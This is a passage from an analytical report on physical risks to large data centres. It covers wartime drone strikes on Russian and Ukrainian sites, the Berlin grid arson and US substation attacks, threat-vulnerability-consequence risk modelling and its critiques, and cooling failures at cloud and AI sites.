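Yandex's surviving sites could not carry all of its normal load, the size of which is not public. After the third strike, the company called its remaining set-up "unstable" and advised cloud customers to use other recovery plans, according to Cybernews' *Drone attack takes another Yandex data center offline* (2026). It arranged for other cloud providers to take over some customers' data and services, and reduced the functions of its own services.

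Yandex reported that cloud customers could reach 90.47% of their data by 23 October, fifteen days after the first strike. By then it had also opened a new site for part of that data. At the end of the month it announced that all services were accessible again, though not with all their functions, according to Kommersant's *«Яндекс» отозвал прежние прогнозы по выручке и EBITDA после атак на дата-центры* (2026). Yandex also withdrew its financial forecasts for 2026, which had included revenue growth of about 20%, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia.

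Services returned in about three weeks, but CNews estimated that restoring the data centres themselves could take up to half a year if there were no further attacks. An estimate based only on the length of the service outage would miss most of the lost capacity.

MiroHost had prepared for the destruction of its Kyiv site by reserving servers in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia. About one customer in twenty was affected, according to a Scientific American article that Interfax-Ukraine (2026) published in Ukrainian. The company's president, Oleksandr Olshansky, said it had in effect doubled its computing capacity to prepare for an attack. Six equal sites would likewise need twice the capacity their workload requires to survive the loss of three.

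The two outcomes are not a fair test of the two strategies, because MiroHost lost one site and a hosting company can move websites more easily than Yandex can move a search engine, a payment system and a taxi service that depend on one another. Servers abroad also can't replace local network equipment, so they would not have reconnected the 100,000 households in Kyiv. Duplicating a large AI site would be much harder to afford, since doubling the reference campus would cost another $38 billion.

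Data also takes longer to travel between sites that are farther apart. In October 2025 Ivan Puzyrevskiy, the chief technology officer of Yandex's cloud business, announced an availability zone of more than 40 megawatts for 2026. According to Puzyrevskiy, in *Infrastructure updates*, data would travel between it and a neighbouring zone in less than a millisecond, which suits banks and retailers. But zones that close together are likely to be within reach of the same attack.

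### Russia's shortage of spare capacity

Russia had little spare data centre capacity for companies that lost more than they held in reserve. In November, Moscow had only about 50 megawatts unused, and customers already occupied nearly 90% of cloud resources nationwide, according to figures from the newspaper Kommersant in TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* (2026). Moscow's unused capacity could not have replaced Kaluga alone at its full design capacity.

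Estimates of the total capacity of Russia's commercial data centres differ by about a factor of two. Vedomosti's *Владельцев ЦОДов обязали за 10 дней зарезервировать 10% мощностей* (2026) cites Andrei Medvedev, the head of PSM, who puts it at 0.9 to 1 gigawatt, and Timofei Voronin, a researcher at Moscow State University, who puts it at about 500 megawatts. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of capacity, since a site receives more power than its servers can use. Even the higher estimate is no more than the capacity of the reference campus.

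On 2 November President Vladimir Putin ordered private data centres to reserve 10% of their space and capacity within ten days. A government subcommittee can require an operator to hand over the reserve within 24 hours, at a capped price, to keep Russian information services running. The reserve would total 90–100 megawatts by one national estimate and at most 50 megawatts by the other.

The decree creates no new capacity. Operators may keep using the reserved part until the government asks for it, so in a full data centre the reserve is equipment already serving someone else. An industry association told Vedomosti that most commercial sites are full and that it is unclear how operators should free up space. Voronin added that installing, connecting and testing servers takes days to weeks, which makes the 24-hour limit hard to meet.

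Foreign capacity could relieve the shortage, and the decree allows temporary use of foreign computing if the subcommittee and the FSB security service agree. But Russian law still bans companies from storing Russians' personal data abroad, according to CNews' *Путин обязал частные ЦОДы резервировать 10% мощностей для экстренных нужд* (2026). An association of online retailers asked the government to exempt companies affected by the attacks until 1 March 2028 at the latest, so that they could use data centres in friendly countries. Cloud companies have been looking for backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus. Ukraine had already placed critical data on servers in allied European countries, so it could restore services from copies that most attacks on its own territory could not reach.

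Russia has to import most of the equipment it needs to replace what was damaged, and both sanctions and high world demand make it difficult to buy, the security researcher Oleg Shakirov told Politico. Yandex may be in a better position. It says it had already invested in reserve capacity and bought the necessary equipment, so it plans no increase in capital spending, according to CNews. For a country under sanctions, equipment bought before an attack is worth more than money to buy replacements afterwards, but a second round of strikes could use up those stocks.

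### What the number of attacks implies for one site

NBC News counted at least 27 attacks on data centres in 2026 up to 17 October, according to *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (Conflict and Environment Observatory, 2026), which calls the figure conservative. The article puts the world total at more than 12,000 data centres. Dividing the attacks by that total gives 0.23% in 290 days, or 0.28% a year, which would mean a return period of about 350 years for any one site.

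That figure, 0.28% a year, is wrong for almost every site. It implies about 0.0002 attacks on Yandex's six data centres in four days, but there were three. It is probably much too high for a data centre in Iowa, far from any war.

The attacks cluster in two wars. By early August, Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centres in the Gulf region, according to Egypt Independent (2026). Adding the three Yandex sites, the Sberbank site and one site for each of the eight Ukrainian companies gives at least 17. Twelve of those attacks fell in the 25 days from 23 September to 17 October. Suppose that 600 data centres, an invented number, were within reach of the two wars and that all 27 attacks fell on them. The yearly rate would be 5.7% for those 600 and zero for the other 11,400, although the world average would still be 0.28%.

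The count has other limits as a measure of risk. It includes attacks whether or not they caused an outage, so a strike that leaves services running counts as much as one that closes a site for months. It may also include several attacks on the same site. The 12,000 data centres range from small server halls to huge campuses, and the campuses may be more attractive targets.

A more useful estimate multiplies the probability of a war within reach of the site by the probability of a hit during that war, as in the earlier calculation for Amazon's zones. The October strikes give a rough estimate of the probability of a hit. In eleven days, Ukraine hit five of the roughly 13 data centres belonging to Yandex, Sberbank and VK, or 38%. This is an upper-end figure because it excludes operators that Ukraine did not attack. The probability also depends on range. Serhiy Petrenko, a former head of Yandex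 Ukraine, estimates that about 80% of Russia's data centres are in Moscow and the surrounding region, where Ukrainian long-range drones can reach them.

The probability also depends on what a site's own government does. A pro-war Russian blogger quoted by The Kyiv Independent wrote that both countries had treated data centres as an informal red line until Russia crossed it. Zelensky also presented the first Yandex strike as retaliation. Ukraine might have struck anyway, because it had been attacking Russian online retailers' warehouses since the summer. Still, an operator in Russia who noticed the attacks in Kyiv on 23 September had fifteen days' warning that the risk had changed, which an average over past years would not have shown.

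### When a data centre is a lawful target

The law of war protects civilian property from attack, but a data centre can lose that protection. Kubo Mačák, a specialist in the field, gives two conditions in Antena 3's *Politico*, a Romanian account of a Politico article. The site must contribute effectively to military operations, and destroying it must offer a concrete military advantage. Storing military secrets or running AI tools for the armed forces could meet the first condition. Hosting propaganda accounts is not enough, according to legal experts in EuroZprávy.cz's *Je to ještě legitimní cíl?*, a Czech account of the same article.

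The two conditions come from Article 52 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which counts an object's intended future use as well as its present use. Whether Ukraine could lawfully attack Sberbank's unfinished site therefore depends on whether the bank or the government intended it for military work, and whether hitting it in October offered a definite advantage.

Even when a site meets both conditions, the expected harm to civilians from an attack must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage. This is hard to judge for a cloud data centre, because the same building may serve an army, a hospital and thousands of shops, and the attacker may not know which of them have backups elsewhere.

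The closest precedent is a case about strikes on Ukraine's power grid. In 2024 judges of the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Russia's former defence minister and its top general over those strikes, according to The Independent's *Ukraine says Russia is illegally targeting the power grid*. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the strikes had targeted civilian objects and that, where an installation might have been a military objective, the expected civilian harm was clearly excessive. The warrants are not convictions, and the case did not involve data centres.

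Joseph Jarnecki of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research institute, told Politico that the strikes on Russian data centres probably violate international humanitarian law. The argument that they are lawful depends on the data centres having a military use. Bendett says that Russia's military AI programmes have traditionally been separate from commercial ones but share some computing resources, chips and specialists with them. This makes it plausible that the data centres contributed to military work, but it does not show that any particular Yandex building did.

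The Sasovo data centre is on the grounds of a machine-tool plant that supplies the defence industry and has been under British sanctions since 2024. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* could not establish whether Ukraine was aiming at the plant, the data centre or both. The answer could affect the legal assessment of the Sasovo strike, but not of the Kaluga strike, where Fire Point named the data centre as the target.

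Neither side can legally justify its strikes as retaliation, because Article 52 also forbids reprisals against civilian objects. Russia's claims about the Kyiv sites must meet the same test as Ukraine's claims about the Russian ones, and the test applies to each building separately. Neither the armed forces nor the data centres' owners are likely to publish the deciding evidence, a record of where each military system ran, during the war.

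## The Berlin cable fire of 2026 and other attacks on power supply

Attacks on power supply also happen in countries at peace. On 3 January 2026 a fire destroyed several high-voltage cables in south-west Berlin, and about 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses lost electricity, some of them until 7 January. The Vulkangruppe (Volcano Group), a German far-left extremist network, claimed responsibility and cited AI's energy demand as one reason.

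There is no sign that any AI data centre was affected. But a large AI site depends on similar cables, usually outside its own fence, and an attack on those cables can shut down the site without touching the building. Danielle Russo, head of the Center for Grid Security at the US organisation SAFE, notes in IEEE Spectrum's *Rising Attacks on Power Grids Push Utilities to Prepare* that physical attacks on energy infrastructure are increasing in countries that are not at war.

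### Four days of repair in Berlin

The fire broke out at about 06:00 on a Saturday, in snow and frost, according to *Resilienz in Berlin*, a review by Broemme, Kroemer and colleagues that the city's mayor commissioned. The grid operator, Stromnetz Berlin, designed two temporary 110-kilovolt connections and started digging. It also rerouted lower-voltage lines, which restored power to two hospitals by the evening.

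About 10,000 households and 300 businesses had power again within 24 hours, according to Computer Weekly's *Berlin anarchists cite AI in attack on key energy infrastructure*. On Tuesday, some 25,500 households and 1,200 businesses were still without power (Euronews, 2026). AFP's *Berlin power restored after blackout* (2026) reports that everyone was reconnected by 2:10 pm on Wednesday. This matches the 104-hour outage given in Wieland's lecture on large power failures, *Großflächige Stromausfälle im Kontext von Hitzeereignissen* (2026).

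Most customers waited less than 104 hours. If reconnection proceeded steadily between the reported figures, households lost about 122,000 household-days of supply. If the operator reconnected nobody between Tuesday noon and the end of the outage, they lost about 136,000. The average affected household was without power for 2.7 to 3 days. Across Berlin's roughly two million households, the loss averaged about an hour and a half each. Broemme and colleagues give the citywide average for 2024 as 8.6 minutes, so the attack caused about as much lost supply as ten years at the 2024 rate.

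The repair was fast because crews built a temporary connection and left the permanent work for later. Berlin had been moving cables apart so that one event could not destroy them together, but that work was only about half finished when the fire broke out.

Berlin had less backup power than it had expected. It lacked generators and had no plan for distributing fuel, so at first each organisation found its own. One clinic used 1,800 litres of diesel in about 20 hours. The reference campus would burn 7.8 million litres a day at full load, assuming about a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour and 30% added for cooling and other overheads. Even with enough generators and two days of fuel, its fuel would run out with 56 of the 104 hours left. To cover them, a 30,000-litre tanker would have to arrive every five and a half minutes.

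Nobody has established what the outage cost. Broemme and colleagues report no injuries and consider the property damage impossible to quantify. The city reimbursed just under €900,000 in hotel bills, according to RTL's *Mega-Blackout in Berlin kostet 900.000 Euro!* (2026). DW's *Power outage costs Berlin economy millions of euros* (2026) reports that most of the 150 companies in one industrial complex could not operate. It also cites a regional business association's count of 3,000 affected companies, compared with the grid operator's 2,200.

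### Who attacked, and why

The Vulkangruppe named "the fossil fuel economy" and "energy-guzzling" digital technologies as its targets. According to Computer Weekly, the group called on others to sabotage power grids, data centres and the chip industry, as well as car makers, airlines, yachts and golf courses. It claimed to have deliberately chosen wealthy districts and apologised to poorer residents. Opposition to AI was clearly part of the motive, but the list of targets is so broad that the attack might well have happened anyway.

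*Consequences of the Berlin blackout* (2026), by the Polish research institute OSW, reports that German authorities confirmed the statement was authentic and that the security services consider a foreign state's involvement unlikely. *Tatverdächtige identifiziert* (Mandurino, 2026) reports that investigators had apparently identified suspects in July.

OSW attributes the January fire and two earlier attacks to the same group. In March 2024 arson on a transmission tower cut the supply to Tesla's car factory near Berlin and stopped production for about a week. In September 2025 another fire cut off about 50,000 households and 2,000 businesses in the city's south-east. According to dpa-AFX's *Anschlag auf Strom in Adlershof* (2026), the letter claiming responsibility for that fire presented it as an attack on the Adlershof technology park and its computing, robotics, space and defence companies.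 A year later the police were still investigating four suspects.

Other attackers have acted separately. A 48-year-old man admitted several attacks on the German grid, and federal prosecutors took over his case in September 2026, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Bundesanwaltschaft übernimmt Ermittlungen zu Strom-Sabotage* (2026). German authorities also blame Russia, China and Iran for attacks on infrastructure, OSW reports. Future risk depends partly on who is responsible, because a government can pay for repeated attempts in several countries at once, while arresting a lone attacker may end the series.

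### Metcalf and Moore County

Two American attacks show that damage to equipment can be a poor guide to loss of service. In April 2013 gunfire damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California. Grid operators avoided a major blackout by rerouting power, but repairs took 27 days and cost more than $15 million. In December 2022 gunfire at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, cut power to about 45,000 customers in near-freezing weather. Duke Energy, the local utility, took about four days to restore service to all of them. An 87-year-old woman died after her oxygen equipment lost power, and the state's medical examiner later ruled her death a homicide.

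| Attack | Customers who lost power | Time to restore service or repair | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf, 2013 | Hardly any | 27 days to repair the substation | More than $15 million |
| Moore County, 2022 | About 45,000 | About 4 days to restore everyone | No settled public figure |
| Berlin, 2026 | About 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses | 104 hours to restore everyone, with a temporary repair | Total unknown; hotel bills alone nearly €0.9 million |

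Of the three attacks, Metcalf took the longest to repair, but a count of blackouts would leave it out because spare capacity elsewhere in the grid kept customers supplied. A 1-gigawatt campus could not rely on the same outcome, because the surrounding lines may not have a gigawatt to spare, especially on a hot afternoon.

The 27-day recovery at Metcalf was also far shorter than the 128-week average wait for a new power transformer. Crews there repaired the damaged units, so the case is little guide to how long recovery takes when transformers are beyond repair.

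### Attacks and threats against data centres

No publicly known peacetime attack has stopped a large AI data centre. The nearest precedent is probably the attack that cut the grid connection of the Tesla factory, a single large industrial customer. HSToday's *Interdependency*, an article on data centres and utilities, notes that an attack on a utility could make a data centre lose computing time, but the disturbances recorded so far between data centres and utilities were not attacks.

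In the best-documented plot against a data centre, a Texas man named Seth Pendley planned to bomb an Amazon data centre in Virginia, hoping to disable about 70% of the internet. Someone alerted the FBI to his online posts, and agents arrested him in April 2021 after he tried to get explosives from an undercover FBI employee. He pleaded guilty and received a ten-year sentence. His estimate was far too high, since no single building carries close to that share of the internet, and Amazon spreads its Virginia region over many sites.

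Much of the recent American violence linked to data centres has targeted people. On 6 April 2026 someone fired about 13 shots at the home of Indianapolis councillor Ron Gibson and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Five days earlier Gibson had voted for a rezoning needed for a data centre, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Political Battle Over Data Centers Turns Violent in Indianapolis* (2026). That month federal prosecutors also charged a Texas man over an alleged attack on a home linked to an AI company, according to Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge*. In June police foiled a plot against a martial arts event at the White House. The accused group's grievances included data centres, according to the Miami Herald (2026).

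These cases show that some opponents of AI are willing to use violence. They are weak evidence about the chance of a long outage, because shooting at a house is far easier than stopping a gigawatt campus. Public hostility is also a poor predictor. Fortune (2026) cites a poll in which 46% of registered American voters had a negative view of AI, but almost none of them will carry out an attack.

The closest recent European case outside the power grid is an arson attack on 23 September 2026 on a Polish ground station for the satellite internet network Starlink. Turkish police later arrested 85 people, according to DCD's *Turkish police make 85 arrests over last month's arson attack*. The number of arrests suggests an organised network, but does not establish whether a government was behind the attack.

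Operators and governments have started to respond. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* reports that the FBI has increased its contact with data centre owners, and that experts told a US House subcommittee the federal government should do more. A supplier quoted in the article reports many more enquiries about security services, but he has a commercial interest, and the enquiries are evidence of concern rather than of attacks.

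### What the grid statistics count

American utilities reported 185 physical attacks or threats against important grid infrastructure in 2023, then a record, according to *Tensions at home and abroad pose growing threat to US grid* (Morehouse, 2024), which draws on Energy Department data. *State of the Interconnection 2025* (WECC, 2025), from the body that oversees the western grid's reliability, reports 220 physical security incidents on that grid in 2024, up from 107 in 2023.

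WECC attributes most of the rise to a single organisation that reported many more minor incidents, so the figures don't show that attacks doubled. The 220 incidents also include assaults, gunfire damage, intrusion, vandalism, theft and suspicious activity, and only saboteurs are trying to interrupt supply. Thieves take copper to sell it, vandals may not know what the equipment does, and someone photographing a fence may be a hobbyist. But a careless thief can cause a larger blackout than a failed saboteur, so motive alone doesn't determine how much an incident matters.

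The Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC), which collects security reports from the North American industry, grades incidents by severity from Level 0 to Level 3. Most incidents in 2024 were Level 1, meaning crime with no effect on the grid, and far fewer than 1% were Level 3. If the same share applied to WECC's 220 incidents, at most two would have reached Level 3.

Researchers can instead count by motive. *From Earth Liberation to Accelerationism*, a study in a journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, includes only extremist attacks and plots against infrastructure in the United States from 1970 to mid-2025. This removes most theft, but it also excludes attacks whose motive nobody has established, such as Metcalf. A data centre operator needs to know how many incidents interrupted supply to a large customer and how long each one lasted. Neither the WECC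 total nor the Energy Department's provides this.

### Risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence

Security planners commonly use a formula that divides the problem into parts:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

*Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005), by Henry Willis and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, defines threat as the probability that someone attempts a particular attack in a given period. Vulnerability is the probability that the attempt causes damage, and consequence is the expected size of the loss if it does. When the period is a year, the product of the three is the expected annual loss.

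If the reference campus faced a 2% chance each year of a serious attempt on its power supply, and 25% of attempts succeeded, the yearly probability of a successful attack would be 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.5%, or a return period of 200 years. Both input numbers are invented. The expected annual loss depends heavily on which equipment fails. The figures in the table apply only if no backup supply covers the affected part of the campus.

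| Damage | Share of campus out | Days out | Loss (gigawatt-days) | Expected annual loss (gigawatt-days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cables, with temporary repair as fast as in Berlin | 100% | 4.3 | 4.3 | 0.02 |
| Transformers, with repair as fast as at Metcalf | 25% | 27 | 6.8 | 0.03 |
| A transformer beyond repair, with no spare | 25% | 896 | 224 | 1.1 |

If threat and vulnerability are the same, the risk in the last row is about fifty times the risk in the first. An operator who cannot estimate the chance of an attack can still reduce the loss it would cause by arranging access to a spare transformer.

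The absence of successful attacks on large AI sites so far does little to narrow the estimate. Suppose these sites have run for a combined 150 site-years, which is also an invented number. If each site faces a 0.5% yearly chance of a successful attack, there is a 47% chance that none would have happened yet. At 2% a year, that chance is still about 5%. The record can therefore rule out only quite high rates, and only if the future resembles the past.

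### When attackers respond to defences

Louis Anthony Cox, an American risk analyst, criticised the formula in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks* (2008). His central objection is that attackers choose their targets. An attacker may move to another substation if the first has a higher wall, but a storm will not. Threat therefore depends on vulnerability and consequence, and an analyst who holds it fixed while changing the defences will get the wrong answer.

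Suppose the campus's power supply has two parts, A and B, and the campus loses 20 gigawatt-days if either is disabled. An attempt succeeds 25% of the time against A and 20% against B. If the chance of an attempt is 2% a year, an attacker who knows these success rates picks A, and the expected annual loss is 0.02 × 0.25 × 20 = 0.10 gigawatt-days. The operator then protects A until only 5% of attempts on it would succeed. Under the formula, the expected loss would fall to 0.02 gigawatt-days, an improvement of 80%, if the threat to A stayed the same. But the attacker switches to B, so the loss falls only to 0.02 × 0.20 × 20 = 0.08 gigawatt-days, an improvement of 20%.

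Berlin may be an example. After the September 2025 attack, Stromnetz Berlin carried out a new risk analysis and increased protection at several other kinds of site before January, according to a written answer to the city's parliament, the Abgeordnetenhaus. The next attack hit a cable bridge. This fits Cox's argument, but the attackers may have chosen the bridge for other reasons or before the protection changed.

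Cox also points out that multiplying averages gives the wrong result when the terms vary together. In the earlier example, the 2% threat and 25% vulnerability could be averages over two equally likely cases. The campus faces either a capable group, with a 3% chance of attempting an attack and a 45% chance of succeeding if it tries, or only amateurs, with a 1% chance of attempting and a 5% chance of succeeding. The yearly probability of a successful attack is then (0.03 × 0.45 + 0.01 × 0.05) / 2 = 0.7%. Multiplying the averages gives 0.5%, which is too low because the attackers who are more likely to try are also more likely to succeed.

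The US National Research Council reached a similar conclusion in its *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010). It agreed that threat, vulnerability and consequence are worth considering, but rejected multiplying them to calculate terrorism risk because the three are usually not independent. It was more positive about the department's models for natural disasters, which have decades of records and do not react to defences.

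### Game theory, expert judgement and scenarios

Barry Ezell and colleagues argued in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010) that a probability of attack can express what the defender knows, even though the attacker chooses deliberately. Analysts can ask experts for a new threat estimate under each proposed defence, which answers the objection to a fixed threat term and removes the error in the example of A and B. However, the estimates depend on experts who have very few attacks on data centres to learn from.

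Game theory can also be used to calculate the attacker's choice. The defender chooses the allocation that makes the attacker's best option as unattractive as possible. In the example, the operator cut the chance of success at A by 20 percentage points. If it can divide those 20 points between the two sites, it should take 12.5 from A and 7.5 from B, which leaves both at 12.5%. The attacker then gains nothing by switching targets, and the expected annual loss is 0.02 × 0.125 × 20 = 0.05 gigawatt-days. This is half the original loss, whereas using all 20 points at A reduces the loss by only a fifth.

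Vicki Bier and colleagues studied a harder version in *Choosing What to Protect* (2007), where the defender does not know which targets the attacker values most. They found that protecting one location makes an attack elsewhere more likely, and that a single defender protecting every location does better than separate defenders each protecting their own. For data centres, this means a company can reduce its own risk by pushing attackers towards a competitor, while the country gains much less. The fixed-threat formula can therefore understate the benefit to the company and overstate the benefit to everyone.

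These models assume that attackers observe the defences and weigh their options sensibly. Pendley thought one data centre complex carried most of the internet. The Vulkangruppe wrote after the Berlin blackout that it would have attacked in warmer weather had it known the effect on residents. A useful model has to include such mistaken beliefs. *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2009), by David Rios Insua and colleagues, does this by having the defender assign probabilities to what the attacker wants, believes and can do. The method is more realistic, but it requires several uncertain estimates of the threat instead of one.

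Scenario planning does not rely on the probability of an attack. Broemme and colleagues use six scenarios, from a long blackout to a war involving Germany, and deliberately give no probability for any of them. They ask that by 2029 Berlin's essential organisations be able to keep their core functions going for ten days without outside help. An operator can test whether it meets this standard without guessing an attacker's intentions, but the standard gives no basis for deciding whether ten days is worth paying for or whether five would be enough.

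For the reference campus, the answer depends on what counts as a core function. Running at full load for ten days would take 78 million litres of diesel, which hardly any site could store. Preserving data, running the control systems and protecting the equipment might need 5% of the load, or 3.9 million litres over the ten days, half of what the campus would burn in a day at full load. The campus would still lose nearly 10 gigawatt-days of computing, but it could restart with its data and equipment intact.

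## The London heatwave of 2022: weather and the loss of cooling

The risk from weather is easier to model than the risk from sabotage because weather doesn't adapt to a site's defences, but it can still disable several backups at once. On 19 July 2022 the United Kingdom had what was then its hottest day on record. Cooling systems failed at Google and Oracle data centres in London, and both companies switched off servers to protect them.

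### A day without cooling in London

The temperature reached 40.3°C in parts of the country (IT Brew, 2022) and 39°C in London (IT Pro, *Google shut down data centre due to multiple cooling failures*). Google Cloud's *Multiple Cloud products experiencing elevated error rates, latencies or service unavailability* (2022) reports that engineers received an alert about two cooling systems at 14:33 local time. At 16:06 Google stopped 42% of the region's preemptible virtual machines, which customers rent cheaply knowing they may stop at short notice. This reduced the heat and freed capacity in the other zones, but it wasn't enough. At 18:05 Google powered down the whole data centre, which held about 35% of the virtual machines in its availability zone.

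Engineers repaired the cooling by 22:13, just over four hours later. Restarting the services took another 14 hours and 15 minutes because the systems had to come back in a safe order. The outage lasted 18 hours and 23 minutes in total, though a small number of machines needed about 17 hours more.

Google also made the outage wider than it needed to be. Its staff accidentally routed internal traffic away from all three zones in the region instead of just one. An old rule for placing data had also left multiple copies of some files dependent on a single data centre, so some customers could not read those files for about an hour and a half.

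Oracle's outage lasted 22 hours, from 13:00 until 11:00 the next day. Two cooler units failed when they had to run above their design limits, according to the company's status report, quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Google and Oracle data centres hit by issues*. Oracle then powered down part of its equipment to prevent uncontrolled hardware failures, Computer Weekly reported. Google blamed a combination of extreme heat and the simultaneous failure of redundant systems, but did not explain why those systems failed.

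The London hospital trust Guy's and St Thomas' also had an outage that day (Data Center Dynamics, 2022). It needed weeks to restore all its systems, many of which were old. The same weather therefore caused a much longer disruption for an organisation that was less able to restart.

Extreme heat weakens redundancy because every cooling unit on a site rejects heat into the same outside air. Suppose the reference campus has five chillers that can each remove 250 megawatts of heat in the weather they were designed for. The campus needs 1,000 megawatts of cooling, so it can lose one chiller. At 40°C each chiller might remove 10% less, or 225 megawatts. All five still remove 1,125 megawatts, but if one fails, the other four remove only 900. The operator must then switch off a tenth of the load, even though the same fault would have caused no outage on a cooler day.

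In 2025 the Met Office, Britain's weather service, estimated a 50% chance of another 40°C day in the UK within 12 years. At a constant yearly probability, that is about 5.6% a year, a return period of 18 years. If every such day stopped the reference campus for as long as Google's outage, the expected annual loss would be 0.056 × 0.77 = 0.04 gigawatt-days. This figure is too high for any one site, because the Met Office's estimate covers the whole country, but it understates the effect of further warming.

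### The Aurora failure in freezing weather

Cooling can also fail in cold weather. On 27 November 2025, temperatures inside a data centre in Aurora, Illinois, rose above 38°C even though it was frigid outside (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025, *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb*). The site houses the trading systems of CME Group, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges, and the failure halted trading for about ten hours.

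CyrusOne, which runs the data centre, said the cooling system became overloaded because staff and contractors had not followed the procedure for draining the cooling towers before a freeze. CME added that the first repair attempts made the problem worse and led several chillers to fail, according to Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025). The site never lost power. CyrusOne eventually restarted some chillers at limited capacity and brought in temporary cooling equipment.

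CyrusOne first told clients about problems at 4:19 a.m. Central time, according to a confidential analysis reviewed for Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025). That left time to prepare, as CME announced the halt more than 16 hours later. CME had a backup site near New York but chose not to use it because its information suggested a brief outage. Amazon's first forecasts of how long its Gulf outage would last were also far too short. An operator who waits for a reliable estimate before moving work elsewhere may lose most of the benefit of a backup.

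The financial consequences went beyond the lost trading hours. Goldman Sachs paused a planned $1.3 billion bond sale for CyrusOne, and Citigroup reminded investors that data centre leases can let tenants leave after cooling failures.

### Cooling failures at newer sites

Several cooling failures in 2026 involved AI computing or the cloud services around it. The clearest weather-related case is Stargate Abilene in Texas, the Oracle site where OpenAI trains and runs models. Unnamed people cited by Insurance Journal (2026) said that winter weather early in the year affected some of the liquid-cooling machinery and that buildings went offline for days. According to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports*, Oracle dismissed press reports of problems at the site as "false and incorrect". The denial was general, so it is unclear whether Oracle disputes the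 winter outage.

Tom's Hardware reported that two of the eight planned buildings were running AI workloads at the time, and that the full site would draw about 1.2 gigawatts. If the two buildings each drew an eighth of that and were out for three days, the loss was about 0.9 gigawatt-days. Neither company has confirmed how many days the outage lasted.

CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, had two cooling faults within a week at one US data centre, according to *CoreWeave* (2026) on outages.live, a site that republishes status reports. On 20 November it powered down some of its computing to reduce heat, in an incident that lasted 17 hours and 39 minutes. On 26 November another fault affected liquid-cooled chips in one hall, and CoreWeave initially had no estimate of when they would return to service. CoreWeave did not attribute either fault to the weather.

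On 7 May, overheating led to a loss of power in one of Amazon's availability zones in Northern Virginia. Amazon's other zones in the region were unaffected, but the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase lost its transaction services for nearly seven hours (Quartz, 2026). Coinbase later found that dependencies in its own architecture had turned a local fault into a halt of nearly all trading (InfoQ, *Coinbase Postmortem Reveals How a Localized AWS Failure Triggered a Multi-Hour Trading*, 2026). The outage also affected SageMaker, which customers use to build and run machine-learning models (CRN, *AWS Confirms Data Center Outage Caused By ‘Thermal Event’*).

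The Next Web's *AWS was hit by overheating in northern Virginia, knocking Coinbase offline* noted that in the days after the failure, Amazon had not explained why the cooling fell behind. Much new AI equipment has gone into Northern Virginia, but it is not known whether its heat contributed to the failure. Amazon had to bring additional cooling online before it could recover the remaining hardware, according to a company update quoted in Futurism's *In Irony-Soaked Incident, Amazon Data Center Shuts Down Due to High Temperatures*.

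A failure in the Netherlands shows how a brief electrical disturbance can stop cooling even when the chillers still have power. Google Cloud (2026) traces it to a three-millisecond voltage drop at 01:24 local time on 16 July. The chillers' controller went offline, and the pumps that circulate chilled water stopped and received no command to restart. The chillers then shut down because no water was flowing. Construction work had put the backup cooling out of use. Staff eventually restarted the pumps by hand, and the last services returned nearly 15 hours after the first customers lost theirs.

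The table shows how much the reference campus would have lost if all of it had stopped for the reported duration of each incident. The actual losses were smaller, because most of the incidents affected only part of a site.

| Incident | Reported cause | Length | Equivalent loss for the reference campus (gigawatt-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, London, July 2022 | Redundant cooling failed in extreme heat | 18 h 23 min | 0.77 |
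| Oracle, London, July 2022 | Coolers ran above their design limits | 22 h | 0.92 |
| CyrusOne, Aurora, November 2025 | Staff did not drain the cooling towers before a freeze | About 10 h | 0.42 |
| Google, Netherlands, July 2026 | Pumps stopped after a voltage drop | 14 h 55 min | 0.62 |
| CoreWeave, 20 November 2026 | Cooling fault, cause not published | 17 h 39 min | 0.74 |

All five are below one gigawatt-day. Nearly 300 outages as long as Google's in London would equal the 224 gigawatt-days in the earlier transformer example.

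### How fast a dense rack heats up

When cooling stops, the coolant absorbs the chips' heat until something switches them off. If no heat escapes, the temperature rises at a rate of

*P* / (*m* × *c*)

where *P* is the power in kilowatts, *m* is the mass of the coolant in kilograms and *c* is its specific heat, the energy needed to warm one kilogram by one degree. For water, *c* is about 4.2 kilojoules.

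Suppose an AI rack draws 120 kilowatts and its share of the cooling loop contains 100 kilograms of water. If the pumps keep running but the chillers stop, the water warms by 120 / (100 × 4.2) = 0.29°C per second, or 20°C in 70 seconds. The other rows change one input at a time.

| Situation | Power (kW) | Water that absorbs the heat (kg) | Warming per minute | Time to warm by 20°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
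| AI rack, chillers stopped | 120 | 100 | 17°C | 70 seconds |
| The same, with a storage tank in the loop | 120 | 600 | 2.9°C | 7 minutes |
| The same rack, pumps stopped, so only the water inside it counts | 120 | 10 | 171°C | 7 seconds |
| Older rack with the same heat capacity as the first row | 10 | 100 | 1.4°C | 14 minutes |

The masses are illustrative. The formula leaves out the heat that metal parts absorb, so real racks warm more slowly. In the seven-second case, the chips would slow down before the water had warmed that much. Older racks mostly use air cooling, but the last row gives one the same heat capacity to isolate the effect of power. With a twelfth of the power, it takes twelve times as long to warm by the same amount.

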